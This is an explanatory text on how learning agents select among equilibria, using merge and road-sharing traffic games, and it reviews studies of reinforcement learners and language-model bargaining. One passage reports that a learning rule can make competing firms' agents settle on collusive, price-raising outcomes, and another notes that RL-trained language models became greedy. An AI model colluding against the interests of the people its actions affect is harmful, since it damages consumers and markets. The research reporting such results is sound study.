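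Suppose ten drivers use the same merge every day and choose between two options, A and B. Each driver chooses the best response to the previous day's split, but picks the other option by mistake 5% of the time. A is the best response only if at least seven of the ten drivers chose it the day before.

- If everyone is choosing A, four mistakes on the same day are enough to make B the best response. This happens about once in 1,000 days.
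- If everyone is choosing B, it takes seven mistakes to make A the best response. This happens about once in 12 million days, or 33,000 years.

In the long run, the group spends less than one day in 10,000 at A. As mistakes become rarer, that share falls towards zero, so only B is stochastically stable. In two-by-two coordination games like this one, rare and equally likely mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when everyone would prefer the other.

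The usual objection is that the long run may be too long to matter. With 100 drivers instead of ten, leaving A would take 34 mistakes on one day, and the average wait would be more than a million times the age of the universe. In practice, a group that started at A would stay there.

The economist Glenn Ellison showed, also in 1993, that the wait can be much shorter if drivers interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 drivers form a ring and each interacts only with the two drivers beside them. If two neighbours choose B by mistake, the drivers next to them each see one A and one B, so they switch to B. B then spreads by two drivers a day and takes over the ring in about seven weeks. A can't spread this way, because a driver who sees one of each prefers B. Whether stochastic stability is a useful prediction therefore depends on which drivers interact.

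#### Costly mistakes are rarer

Learners may also make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders and chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T is again the temperature. If the other driver stays, a driver loses 2 (5 − 3) by leaving A and 4 (4 − 0) by leaving B. At a temperature of 0.5, a driver who reconsiders leaves A 1.8% of the time and B only 0.03% of the time. Two drivers who learn this way spend about 98% of their time at B and 2% at A.

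This follows from a general result for potential games. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) explain that log-linear learning selects the outcome with the highest potential as the randomness vanishes. In the merge game, where the potential tracks payoffs instead of costs, it is 4 when both drivers choose B, 2 when both choose A and 0 otherwise. The potential measures the drivers' incentives to switch, not how well off they are, so the equilibrium with the highest potential can be the worse one.

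### How mistakes can settle a bargain

The road-share game has a range of efficient equilibria, one for each way of splitting the surplus. Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement point, which is known as the Nash bargaining solution. He derived it from principles including that the agreement should be efficient and should treat identical bargainers alike. He also showed that when players are slightly unsure which demands can be met, the outcome of the demand game approaches the same agreement as that uncertainty shrinks to zero.

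In a second 1993 paper, Young showed that learners can approximately reach the Nash bargaining solution without knowing the theory. In his model, members of two large groups meet in pairs to divide a pie. Each looks at a random sample of the other group's past demands and usually makes the demand that would have done best against it, but occasionally makes a mistake. If mistakes are rare and demands can vary in small steps, the groups spend almost all their time near one division. That division is the Nash bargaining solution when both groups are equally well informed.

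A side that loses little by conceding is easier to push. Suppose the custom is to split 100 points 70–30, and demands are whole numbers. If some members of the weaker group ask for 31 by mistake, members of the stronger group can keep demanding 70 and sometimes get nothing, or accept 69. Accepting 69 is better once more than 1/70 (1.4%) of the demands they sample are for 31. For the weaker group to do better by accepting 29 instead of 30, more than 1/30 (3.3%) of the demands they sample would have to be for 71. The 70–30 custom therefore tends to drift towards equality. At 50–50, the threshold is 2% for both sides, which makes this the hardest division to leave.

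#### The numerical road-share example

In the worked road-share example, the disagreement point is the mixed speed of 47.5 km/h. If the HVs have a share p1 of the road and the AVs have p2, their gains are

- HVs: 52.5 − 30/p1
- AVs: 52.5 − 20/p2

With p1 + p2 = 1, the product of these gains is highest when the HVs' share of the surplus, λ, is about 0.505. The split is nearly even because the surplus is small, so each class's speed rises almost in proportion to the extra road it gets, whatever the exact shape of its speed function.

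Mistakes would also help traffic leave the inefficient mixed state. If the AVs bid 40% by accident while the HVs bid for the whole road, the AVs lose nothing, and the HVs can then gain by bidding 60%, which separates the classes. Leaving a separated state requires more mistakes, so mistakes favour the efficient outcome here, unlike in the merge game.

This prediction doesn't fit the I-80 study well, since the study classified only 13.83% of snapshots as separated. One possible reason is that bids in the model belong to whole vehicle classes, while a single driver's mistake on a real freeway hardly changes how much road all the cars or all the trucks use.

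#### Comparing the reported splits

In the two studies of road sharing, Chen and colleagues estimated much less even splits, with HVs getting 65% of the surplus on the simulated ring road and cars getting 81% on I-80. Neither number can be compared directly with the 0.505 in the worked example, because the speed functions differ. The worked example uses straight lines, the simulation uses a standard car-following formula, and the I-80 study uses curves fitted to cars and trucks.

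The difference in speed functions probably matters little for the ring road, where the surplus was also small. It could matter a lot for I-80, where trucks used very little of the road. Suppose cars need at least 82% of the road and trucks at least 3%, which leaves a surplus of 15%. Even a small part of that surplus would multiply the trucks' share of the road, so each further addition would raise their speed less. With straight-line speed functions, the Nash solution would then give cars about 69% of the surplus. The estimate of 81% is therefore not clear evidence against Nash bargaining, especially as the I-80 surplus figures are doubtful. Nor is the ring-road estimate, because the fitted model's errors are much larger than the difference in speed between λ = 0.505 and λ = 0.65.

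Young's model also predicts that the better-informed group gets more, because a few unusual demands have less influence on a large sample. A fleet that pools the experience of all its cars should therefore have an advantage over individual human drivers. In the worked example, AVs that sampled twice as much of the past as the HVs would get about two-thirds of the surplus. The ring-road estimate suggests the opposite, though that simulation has no equivalent of Young's samples of past demands.

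### When slow learners gain

Another possible explanation for the HVs' larger share is that they didn't adapt at all. In 2003, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that when two species benefit from each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with more of the benefit. They called this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, in which a species must constantly evolve to keep up.

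In the one-lane gap, a difference in learning speed can decide who goes first. Going is the better choice if the other driver goes less than 3/14 of the time, or about 21%. Suppose both drivers start by going half the time. Going is then too dangerous, so both start to yield more often. The faster learner's rate of going drops below 21% first, which makes going the better choice for the slower learner. The slower learner still goes nearly half the time, so the faster one does best to keep yielding. The slower learner ends up always going first.

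The result reverses if both drivers start out timid. If each goes 10% of the time at first, both learn to go more often, and the faster learner passes 21% first. The slower one then does better to yield. So being slow helps only when learners start out demanding too much. Agents that begin by acting at random demand too much at the gap, so the slower one would have the advantage there.

On the ring road, the AVs did all the adapting, because they learned to drive around HVs that followed a fixed rule. This fits the Red King effect, but no one has tested whether the effect explains the split. A fixed rule alone would not give the HVs an advantage, since a driver who always yields also never adapts and gains nothing. The rule would also have to be demanding, but part of it requires HVs to clear the overtaking lane. The HVs' longer headways alone would account for a split of about 60%, so there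 is less to explain than the split suggests.

Researchers could test whether the Red King effect is responsible by letting both classes learn and varying their learning rates. If it is, slowing the AVs' learning should move the split in their favour. The test would also have to vary the starting behaviour, which can reverse the effect.

### Algorithms that look for efficient equilibria

Which equilibrium is stochastically stable depends on which mistakes are likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistake rates can differ from one situation to another, some choice of rates will make any given strict equilibrium the stable one. (An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating alone.) This weakens stochastic stability as a prediction, since an analyst rarely knows the rates. The result is still useful to engineers, because they can design how their agents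 explore.

#### Content and discontent agents

In 2014, Jason Marden, H. Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published a rule that makes agents restless when their payoffs are low. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every agent is either content or discontent, and a small number ε controls the randomness. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A content agent repeats its last action, except that it tries another with probability ε^c. The constant c is at least the number of agents.
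2. A discontent agent picks an action at random.
3. A content agent stays content if nothing has changed. Otherwise, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − payoff), and discontent if not.

In the merge game, dividing all payoffs by 5 gives 1 each when both drivers choose A and 0.8 each when both choose B. If two discontent drivers both try A, both become content for certain. If they both try B and ε is 0.01, each becomes content with probability 0.4, and both do with probability 0.16. The drivers are therefore more likely to settle at A, the opposite of what happens when all mistakes are equally likely.

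As ε approaches zero, agents spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if it isn't an equilibrium. This requires the game to be interdependent, which means that every group of agents is affected by what the others do. In the earlier merge game, where pushing always gave a driver a higher payoff, the rule would select mutual courtesy because its total of 6 is the highest. A related 2012 rule by Bary Pradelski and Young selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total, if one exists.

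*Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that a rule of this kind still selects the outcome with the highest total welfare when random disturbances make payoffs noisy, as they would in traffic.

The main practical problem is that learning is slow. With ε = 0.01, a content agent experiments once in 10,000 rounds when there are two agents and once in 10^20 rounds when there are ten. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) makes the same criticism of this whole line of work. The guarantees in this work require exploration to fade away, and less exploration means slower learning.

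#### Games with several moves

These rules were designed for one-shot games played repeatedly, but a real merge involves many decisions in a row. Zhang and colleagues' framework (revised in 2026) extends the rules to games with a fixed number of steps. One part of the algorithm estimates the value of each combination of actions in each situation, including its later consequences. The other part treats those values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies the designer's chosen selection rule.

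Zhang and colleagues prove that a learning rule selects outcomes by the same criterion in the longer game. Log-linear learning still selects the outcome with the highest potential, and the rule by Marden and colleagues still selects the one with the highest total payoff. But the conditions each rule needs must now hold in every situation and at every step.

One test of both rules used a two-step hunting game. Two hunters get 3.75 each if both go for a stag at both steps, or 1 each if both settle for a hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards the hare and the other rule towards the stag. The test shows that changing only the selection rule can change the equilibrium. The game is very small, though, and the method requires every agent to see the others' actions and store a value for every combination of actions. The proofs also don't establish how long learning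 takes.

#### Assuming that the others will cooperate

Pareto actor-critic, an algorithm by Christianos and colleagues, addresses the starting-point problem. Each agent evaluates its own actions as if the others will respond in the way that gives it the highest payoff. In the merge game, each driver therefore values A at 5 and B at 4, regardless of how the other is currently behaving, so both learn to choose A.

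This makes sense only in a no-conflict game, where all agents have the same favourite outcomes. The algorithm found an efficient equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games of this type and in three larger payoff tables. Of the algorithms compared, it was also the only one that solved all three of the study's more complex tasks, in which agents had to cooperate to push a boulder or collect food. This evidence is experimental, and the agents trained together using shared information. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. An approximate version handles more agents, but it reached a worse equilibrium in one three-agent game.

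The assumption fails in many traffic conflicts. At the one-lane gap, each driver most wants to go while the other yields. If each expected the other to yield, both would go and crash. In the road-share game, both classes would claim the whole surplus, and traffic would stay mixed.

#### One bit of communication

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, allow the agents' interests to conflict but let them communicate. The agents repeatedly pick strategies at random and try each combination for a while. Each agent then checks whether it could have done noticeably better with another strategy. If so, it broadcasts a 0. Otherwise, it broadcasts a 1 with a probability that rises with its own payoff. At the end, each agent adopts the strategy it had used most often when everyone sent a 1.

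In the merge game, the drivers never both send a 1 after mismatched choices, because at least one of them could do better by choosing differently. The probabilities of sending a 1 can be set so that both drivers send it every time they try A together, but only a quarter of the time they try B together. After 400 trials, both drivers would have sent a 1 together about 100 times for A and about 25 times for B, so both would adopt A.

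The designer can choose which equilibrium counts as best, such as the one with the highest sum or product of payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution maximises this product when payoffs are measured as gains over the disagreement point.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total welfare lost compared with always playing the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, except for one linear term. The linear term arises because agents evaluate their strategies while others are still experimenting slightly, so they may misjudge which equilibrium is best. Unlike the results that hold only in the limit, this guarantee covers a finite period, but it requires a single best equilibrium and trials long enough for accurate estimates.

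There has to be a single best equilibrium, as an example with three cars at a junction shows. Suppose only one car can go, and the total is the same whichever one does. There are then three equally good equilibria, and each car yields in two of them. Each car would therefore see more approvals for yielding than for going, so all three would yield. Kiremitci and colleagues note that agents could avoid this problem if they could see one another's actions.

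Searching by random trial is also slow when agents have many strategies. A car with three possible actions in each of 20 situations has about 3.5 billion strategies. The original method needs every agent to receive messages reliably from every other agent. Kiremitci and Sayin relaxed that condition in September 2026 for repeated one-shot games. Their agents exchange messages only with current neighbours, over links that can fail, and pass on time-stamped records of who was content. This is closer to how cars could communicate by radio.

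### Selecting the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) gives a rule for which equilibrium players learn, based on the worst-off player's payoff rather than the total payoff. The rule extends a result for one-shot games from *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) to games that continue indefinitely and in which players may see only noisy signs of what the others did.

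Each player has a belief about how the others behave and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. After a period of play, the player may test the belief against what happened. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player usually keeps it but draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number and V is the player's expected discounted payoff. The designer chooses f to be an increasing function, so players with higher expected payoffs explore less.

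Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the players is as high as possible. Wrong beliefs don't last, because tests reject them. Once all beliefs are accurate, play changes only if someone explores, and the player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to do so. Play therefore stays longest at the outcome where the lowest f(V) is highest.

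In the merge game, suppose f(V) equals the payoff and ξ is 0.1. A driver whose belief passes the test explores once in 10,000 tests at B, but once in 100,000 at A. The drivers therefore spend more time at A. In the road-share example, applying the same f to both classes' speeds would select the division with equal speeds, λ = 0.6. This is closer to the ring-road estimate than the Nash solution is, though the simulated AVs learned in a completely different way.

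Giving players different functions can favour one of them. At the one-lane gap, suppose the first car's f is half its payoff and the second car's f equals its payoff. The lower of the two f values is 1 when the first car goes first and 0.5 when the second does. Learning then selects the equilibrium in which the first car goes first, because that car would be very likely to explore if it had to yield. The player more prone to explore gains here, unlike in the Red King effect, where the slower player gains.

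The theorem has several conditions:

- Payoffs and the course of the game change smoothly with the players' policies.
- The range of possible beliefs is fine enough, and best responses are only slightly random.
- Every situation in the game can arise from every other.
- What players observe is enough to tell different policies apart.
- One player's change of belief can be enough to make everyone's beliefs wrong.
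- Tests give wrong results much less often than players explore.

#### From selection to collusion

Wang and Wu apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If every firm could earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium, patient firms with enough memory can sustain those profits by punishing anyone who deviates. The learning rule selects the equilibrium with the highest minimum profit, so with accurate enough monitoring and suitable settings, every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount.

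A longer memory never lowers the minimum that learning selects, because firms can always ignore the extra information. The same reasoning should apply to two drivers who repeatedly meet at the merge where each gains by pushing. If they are patient and remember enough, the rule would select mutual courtesy, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

The evidence consists entirely of proofs and applies only to this learning rule. It does not explain the high prices in the Q-learning experiments, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that those programs were almost never in equilibrium. The method also requires players to know the rules and payoffs well enough to calculate their best responses, and to coordinate when they test their beliefs and restart the game. The number of situations to consider grows quickly with memory. Wang and Wu acknowledge these limits and leave a decentralised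 version that works at scale to future research.

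## Do learning agents reach efficient agreements when they bargain?

Most learning rules that select a good equilibrium assume that every agent follows the same rule. But different companies may train their bargaining agents separately, and the agents' demands can clash even if each has learned a reasonable way to divide a surplus.

In the worked road-share example, a small mismatch between bids is enough to prevent an efficient agreement. Suppose the HVs' bargainer aims for equal speeds and bids for 60% of the road, while the AVs' bargainer aims for the Nash bargaining solution and bids for 40.45%. Either plan would let both classes drive at about 50 km/h, but the bids add up to 100.45%, so the classes mix and everyone drives at 47.5 km/h.

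### Several reasonable agreements

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-efficient equilibria and the players prefer different ones. Its simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
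|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Which concert is fairer depends on the principle. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. If both players follow the same coin toss, they average 3 and 1.5, which is the Nash bargaining solution because it has the highest product of payoffs.

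In a plain cooperation problem, such as the merge where each driver gains by pushing in, all three principles favour mutual courtesy. At the one-lane gap, the drivers want different outcomes but are in identical positions, so tossing a fair coin is an obvious compromise. The concert game is asymmetric, so it has no obvious compromise. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when designers train their agents to follow different principles.

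### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents and then matched agents from different training runs. They used two learning methods that were already known to produce cooperation:

- In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), each agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other learns. The designer doesn't specify what counts as fair.
- In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a principle, such as the highest total payoff. The agent learns one policy that serves this principle and another that punishes, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection.

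The agents played four games. Two were repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the concert game. The other two were grid games in which players collect coins. In the standard Coin Game, cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour. In the bargaining version, the players earn the most in total by always collecting shared coins together, but one benefits more. The other player can catch up by sometimes taking a coin alone.

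Agents from different training runs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the standard Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, agents from different runs did slightly worse than agents trained together when both followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different principles.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues report average payoffs for the repeated concert game over 40 training runs in their March 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*.

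| Method and principle | Agents trained together | Agents from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, no stated principle | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both avoid inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

The LOLA result shows that agents can clash even when their designers did not choose different principles. Some runs settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating between them. All three outcomes are efficient, but agents from different runs often failed to coordinate when paired, and their payoffs fell by about half.

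In the last row, one agent went to Bach every time and the other to Stravinsky. The payoffs were the same even when each agent always chose the concert that the other preferred. Going to different concerts isn't an equilibrium, since either agent could gain by switching to the other's concert. Neither switched, because both had stopped learning and tit-for-tat responds only to actions it classifies as defection.

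In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents had the opposite problem: they sometimes mistook agents following a different principle for defectors and punished them. Stastny and colleagues scored this game from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible result under one of the principles). When both agents maximised the total, they scored 0.82. When the second agent avoided inequality instead, the score fell to 0.12.

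These results come from small games and from agents selected for doing well with their training partners. The researchers also discarded some runs in which agents failed to learn the intended behaviour. The experiments therefore show that competent agents can clash, but not how often they would in practice.

### Flexibility can be exploited

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues let an agent accept several principles. If the agent detects that the other agent is following a different acceptable principle, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles on that list. In the concert game, agents with at least one principle in common came close to an efficient outcome.

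But a flexible agent ends up following whatever principle a rigid partner insists on. The working draft tests a simple version in which agents announce the principles they accept and choose at random among those they share. Two companies deciding how to design their agents would then face these payoffs:

| | Second agent insists on Stravinsky | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
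| First agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This has the same structure as the one-lane gap, with insisting in place of going. If both agents are flexible, either company can gain by making its agent rigid. A company expects to do better by insisting if it thinks the other will insist less than a third of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, each company insists a third of the time, so their agents clash in one pairing out of nine.

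Better training can't remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent's policy belongs to an equilibrium that follows the principle its owner prefers. The first agent can't average more than 2 against a partner playing the Stravinsky equilibrium, because a policy that did so would be a profitable deviation, and an equilibrium has none. For the same reason, the second agent can't average more than 1. The coin toss would give them 3 and 1.5. Any pair that does better than 2 and 1 must include an agent that could be exploited.

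The remedy also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, since otherwise it can't tell whether the other is following a different principle or defecting. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be unrealistic, because people have reasons to misstate their preferences.

### How a population settles on a division

Agents that keep learning after they meet can develop shared expectations, although these may be unequal. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) explored this with a simplified version of Young's bargaining model in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, which became a chapter of the book *Social Dynamics* in 2001.

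In each encounter, two agents play the Nash demand game, but can demand only 30%, 50% or 70% of the pie. They learn much as in Young's model, except that each agent remembers only what its own most recent opponents demanded.

When all the agents look alike, they often learn to demand half of the pie. But they can also get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where everyone demands either 70% or 30%. An agent that has never met anyone demanding half has no reason to try it, because any opponent who demands 30% leaves room for a demand of 70%. Many pairs both demand 70% and get nothing, while others both demand 30% and leave 40% of the pie unclaimed. In one simulation, the average agent got only about a quarter of the pie, and this state lasted for more than a billion periods.

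Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a visible label, dark or light, that had no effect on its abilities. Agents remembered the demands of the two groups separately. Three of the simulations, each with 50 agents per group and a different random start, ended quite differently:

- Agents shared equally both within and between groups.
- Agents shared equally within each group, but dark agents took 70% whenever they met light ones.
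- Dark agents shared equally among themselves and took 70% from light agents, who were in a fractious state among themselves.

A 70–30 division between groups is efficient, since nothing is wasted, and it is also self-sustaining. Light agents expect dark agents to demand 70%, so they ask for 30%, which confirms the dark agents' expectations.

As in Young's model, equal sharing is the most stable outcome in the very long run. With a memory of 20 encounters, a dark agent stops demanding 70% once six of the light agents it remembers have asked for half and the rest for 30%. An agent used to equal sharing lowers its demand to 30% only after nine of its last 20 opponents have demanded 70%. But agents in the unequal state may never reach equal sharing. Such moves were so rare, even with ten agents in each group, that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to measure how long they take.

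AV and HV are visible labels too, although the two classes differ in ways that matter. If AVs became known for giving way, this model suggests others could keep expecting them to do so even after the original reasons no longer applied.

### Two language models bargain over a road

In the road-share experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the two copies of Gemma 3 12B have one conversation of up to five rounds to make bids that fit on the road. Before each public bid, a copy writes a private target. One copy, chosen at random, always moves first. Each round after the first lowers the value of a share by 10%, and if the copies deadlock, the road is divided in proportion to the densities.

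Zhou and colleagues varied the densities (45 combinations), the instructions to each side (four combinations) and whether the models received background information about traffic. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 1,080 trials.

| Instructions | Agreement with traffic knowledge | Agreement without it | Average rounds with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 29.63% | 3.77 |
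| Only the HV side fair | 54.81% | 70.37% | 2.82 |
| Only the AV side fair | 83.70% | 85.93% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | nearly all | 1.10 |

#### The cost of deadlock

When the densities are equal and the two sides fail to agree, each gets half the road after five rounds. That half is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an immediate equal split. Whatever the densities, deadlock still divides the whole road, but the delay reduces its value by 34%.

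Two selfish players who fully understood these rules would never reach deadlock. In the last round, the second mover can refuse any deal and get its fallback share, so in the round before, it should accept anything worth at least 0.9 times that share. The same reasoning extends back to the first round, where, at equal densities, the first mover should claim about 0.67 and the second should accept the remaining 0.33.

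The aggressive models instead agreed in 43 of 135 trials with traffic knowledge. The average number of rounds implies that at least 37 of those deals came in the first round. Further bargaining rarely led to a deal, since at most 6 of the roughly 98 pairs that continued ever agreed.

Even when agents reached an agreement, delay could reduce its value. In one trial between two fair models, the HV side opened by bidding 0.40. The AV side could have taken the remaining 0.60 at once, but bid 0.70. They agreed in the third round on 0.65 for the AVs, which was worth 0.53 after discounting.

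#### Why equal densities were hardest

Aggressive pairs agreed in only 1 of 15 trials (6.67%) at equal densities, compared with 35% at unequal ones. Fifteen trials are too few to give a precise rate, but equal densities also had the lowest agreement rates when only one side was fair, at 60% with a fair AV side and 47% with a fair HV side.

This is surprising because a 50–50 split is the obvious compromise when the sides are equal. A likely explanation is that aggressive models of equal standing both propose taking more than half when neither is instructed to seek a fair split, whereas a side with few vehicles proposes taking less.

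Among aggressive pairs that did agree, the AVs' share rose with their share of the traffic, but less than proportionally. On average, AVs got 4.6 percentage points more than their share of the traffic when they were the minority and 9.1 points less when they were the majority.

#### Fairness and traffic knowledge

Adding traffic knowledge made agreement less likely when only the HV side was instructed to be fair. This knowledge included human drivers' need for larger safety gaps, which the HV model used to justify larger claims. Models can interpret an instruction to be fair in different ways, and extra information can make their interpretations differ more.

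When both sides were fair, almost every trial ended in a deal, but not always an efficient one. The study counted a deal as efficient if it used more than 80% of the road. Only 98 of 135 trials (72.59%) met this criterion with traffic knowledge, and 56.30% did without traffic knowledge. The other deals left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed because both sides asked for too little. A first-round deal that uses 70% of the road is still worth more in total than deadlock (0.70 compared with 0.66).

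#### Neither an equilibrium test nor learning

These results don't test the one-shot road-share game. Zhou and colleagues used different payoffs and a different fallback, and they judged a deal's efficiency by how much width it used. In the worked road-share example, the two minimum road shares add up to 95% of the road. A deal that used 85% would count as efficient by the study's measure, but at least one class would drive more slowly than in mixed traffic. Zhou and colleagues say that they examine bargaining behaviour and do not establish equilibria.

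The experiment also doesn't show a learned outcome. The models respond to earlier bids in the same conversation, but their parameters don't change. Each trial starts with a fresh pair that has no memory of earlier trials, so a deadlock in one doesn't make deadlock less likely in the next. The agents in Axtell and colleagues' model, by contrast, carry their experience from one opponent to another, which is how a population can develop a norm. Letting the same two models bargain repeatedly, with a record of past results, would show whether they learn to avoid deadlock.

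### Other negotiations between language models

Agents fail to agree much less often in some other settings. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and price for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. In the main comparison, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal.

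The difference from the road experiment isn't surprising, because failing to agree left both sides with nothing, whereas on the road it brought a guaranteed share. The models could also explicitly accept an offer, and most were more capable than Gemma 3 12B.

Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium for players who update their beliefs from each other's offers. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average in that equilibrium, but the models took 2.98. They captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting but only 66.2% after, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The most capable models found the best deals but took the longest. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

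Models from different providers also divided the surplus differently. When bargaining with copies of themselves, OpenAI's models gave the buyer 40% of the surplus on average, Google's gave 50% and Alibaba's gave 70%. OpenAI sellers therefore averaged 60% and Alibaba buyers 70%, and they can't both get those shares when they bargain with each other. When the providers' strongest models faced one another, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Capability alone didn't determine who gained, since Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against other providers' models.

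#### Missing a deal that everyone would accept

Some bargaining failures don't involve competing ideas of fairness. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a Qwen model each represented a different group. One copy requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. Two of the four plans left every group better off than the fallback.

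In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer, representing the first group, offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group vetoed it, so every group got its fallback points. Another available plan would have given the first group 57 points and left the other two better off than the fallback did.

Without help, the proposers reached a mutually beneficial agreement in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31 of 60. The voters approved all 37 mutually beneficial offers and vetoed the other 83, so the failures came from the proposers' choice of offers. Even with help, the proposers did only about as well as if they had chosen plans at random, which would produce a mutually beneficial offer half the time.

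The same weakness appears in negotiations over several issues. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models accurately worked out the other side's preferences but didn't reliably use them to get better deals. Opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring models to state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the agreements more efficient. In simulated consumer purchases, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) attributes most deadlocks to models that persist in negotiating. Buyers often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum.

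### Training language models to bargain

Training can change these habits, though not always for the better. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own results. In all three games, the agents became greedy, and the average reward fell to what agents get when they all act greedily.

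In one of the games, agents divide items that they value differently. If their claims to an item exceed the supply, each gets an amount proportional to its claim. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. One agent values a hat at 10 and a book at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each claims only its favourite items, each gets 100. If one claims everything while the other claims only its favourites, the first gets 105 and the second gets 50. If both claim everything, each gets 55. Each agent does better by claiming everything, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had claimed only their favourites, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

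Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for smaller networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour. Ordinary training reinforces actions that have a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds another term:

β × γ × (the other agent's advantage now) × (discounted sum of one's own past advantages)

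Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The term reinforces actions that help the other agent if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and discourages them if it has gone badly. Models trained with this term earned more together than models trained in the ordinary way, and greedy opponents couldn't exploit them.

This method needs both agents' rewards during training, which competing companies may not want to share. The item-dividing game gives both agents the same total value in each round, so an equal outcome is an obvious target. Pairing agents from separate training runs in an asymmetric game, as Stastny and colleagues did, would be a harder test.
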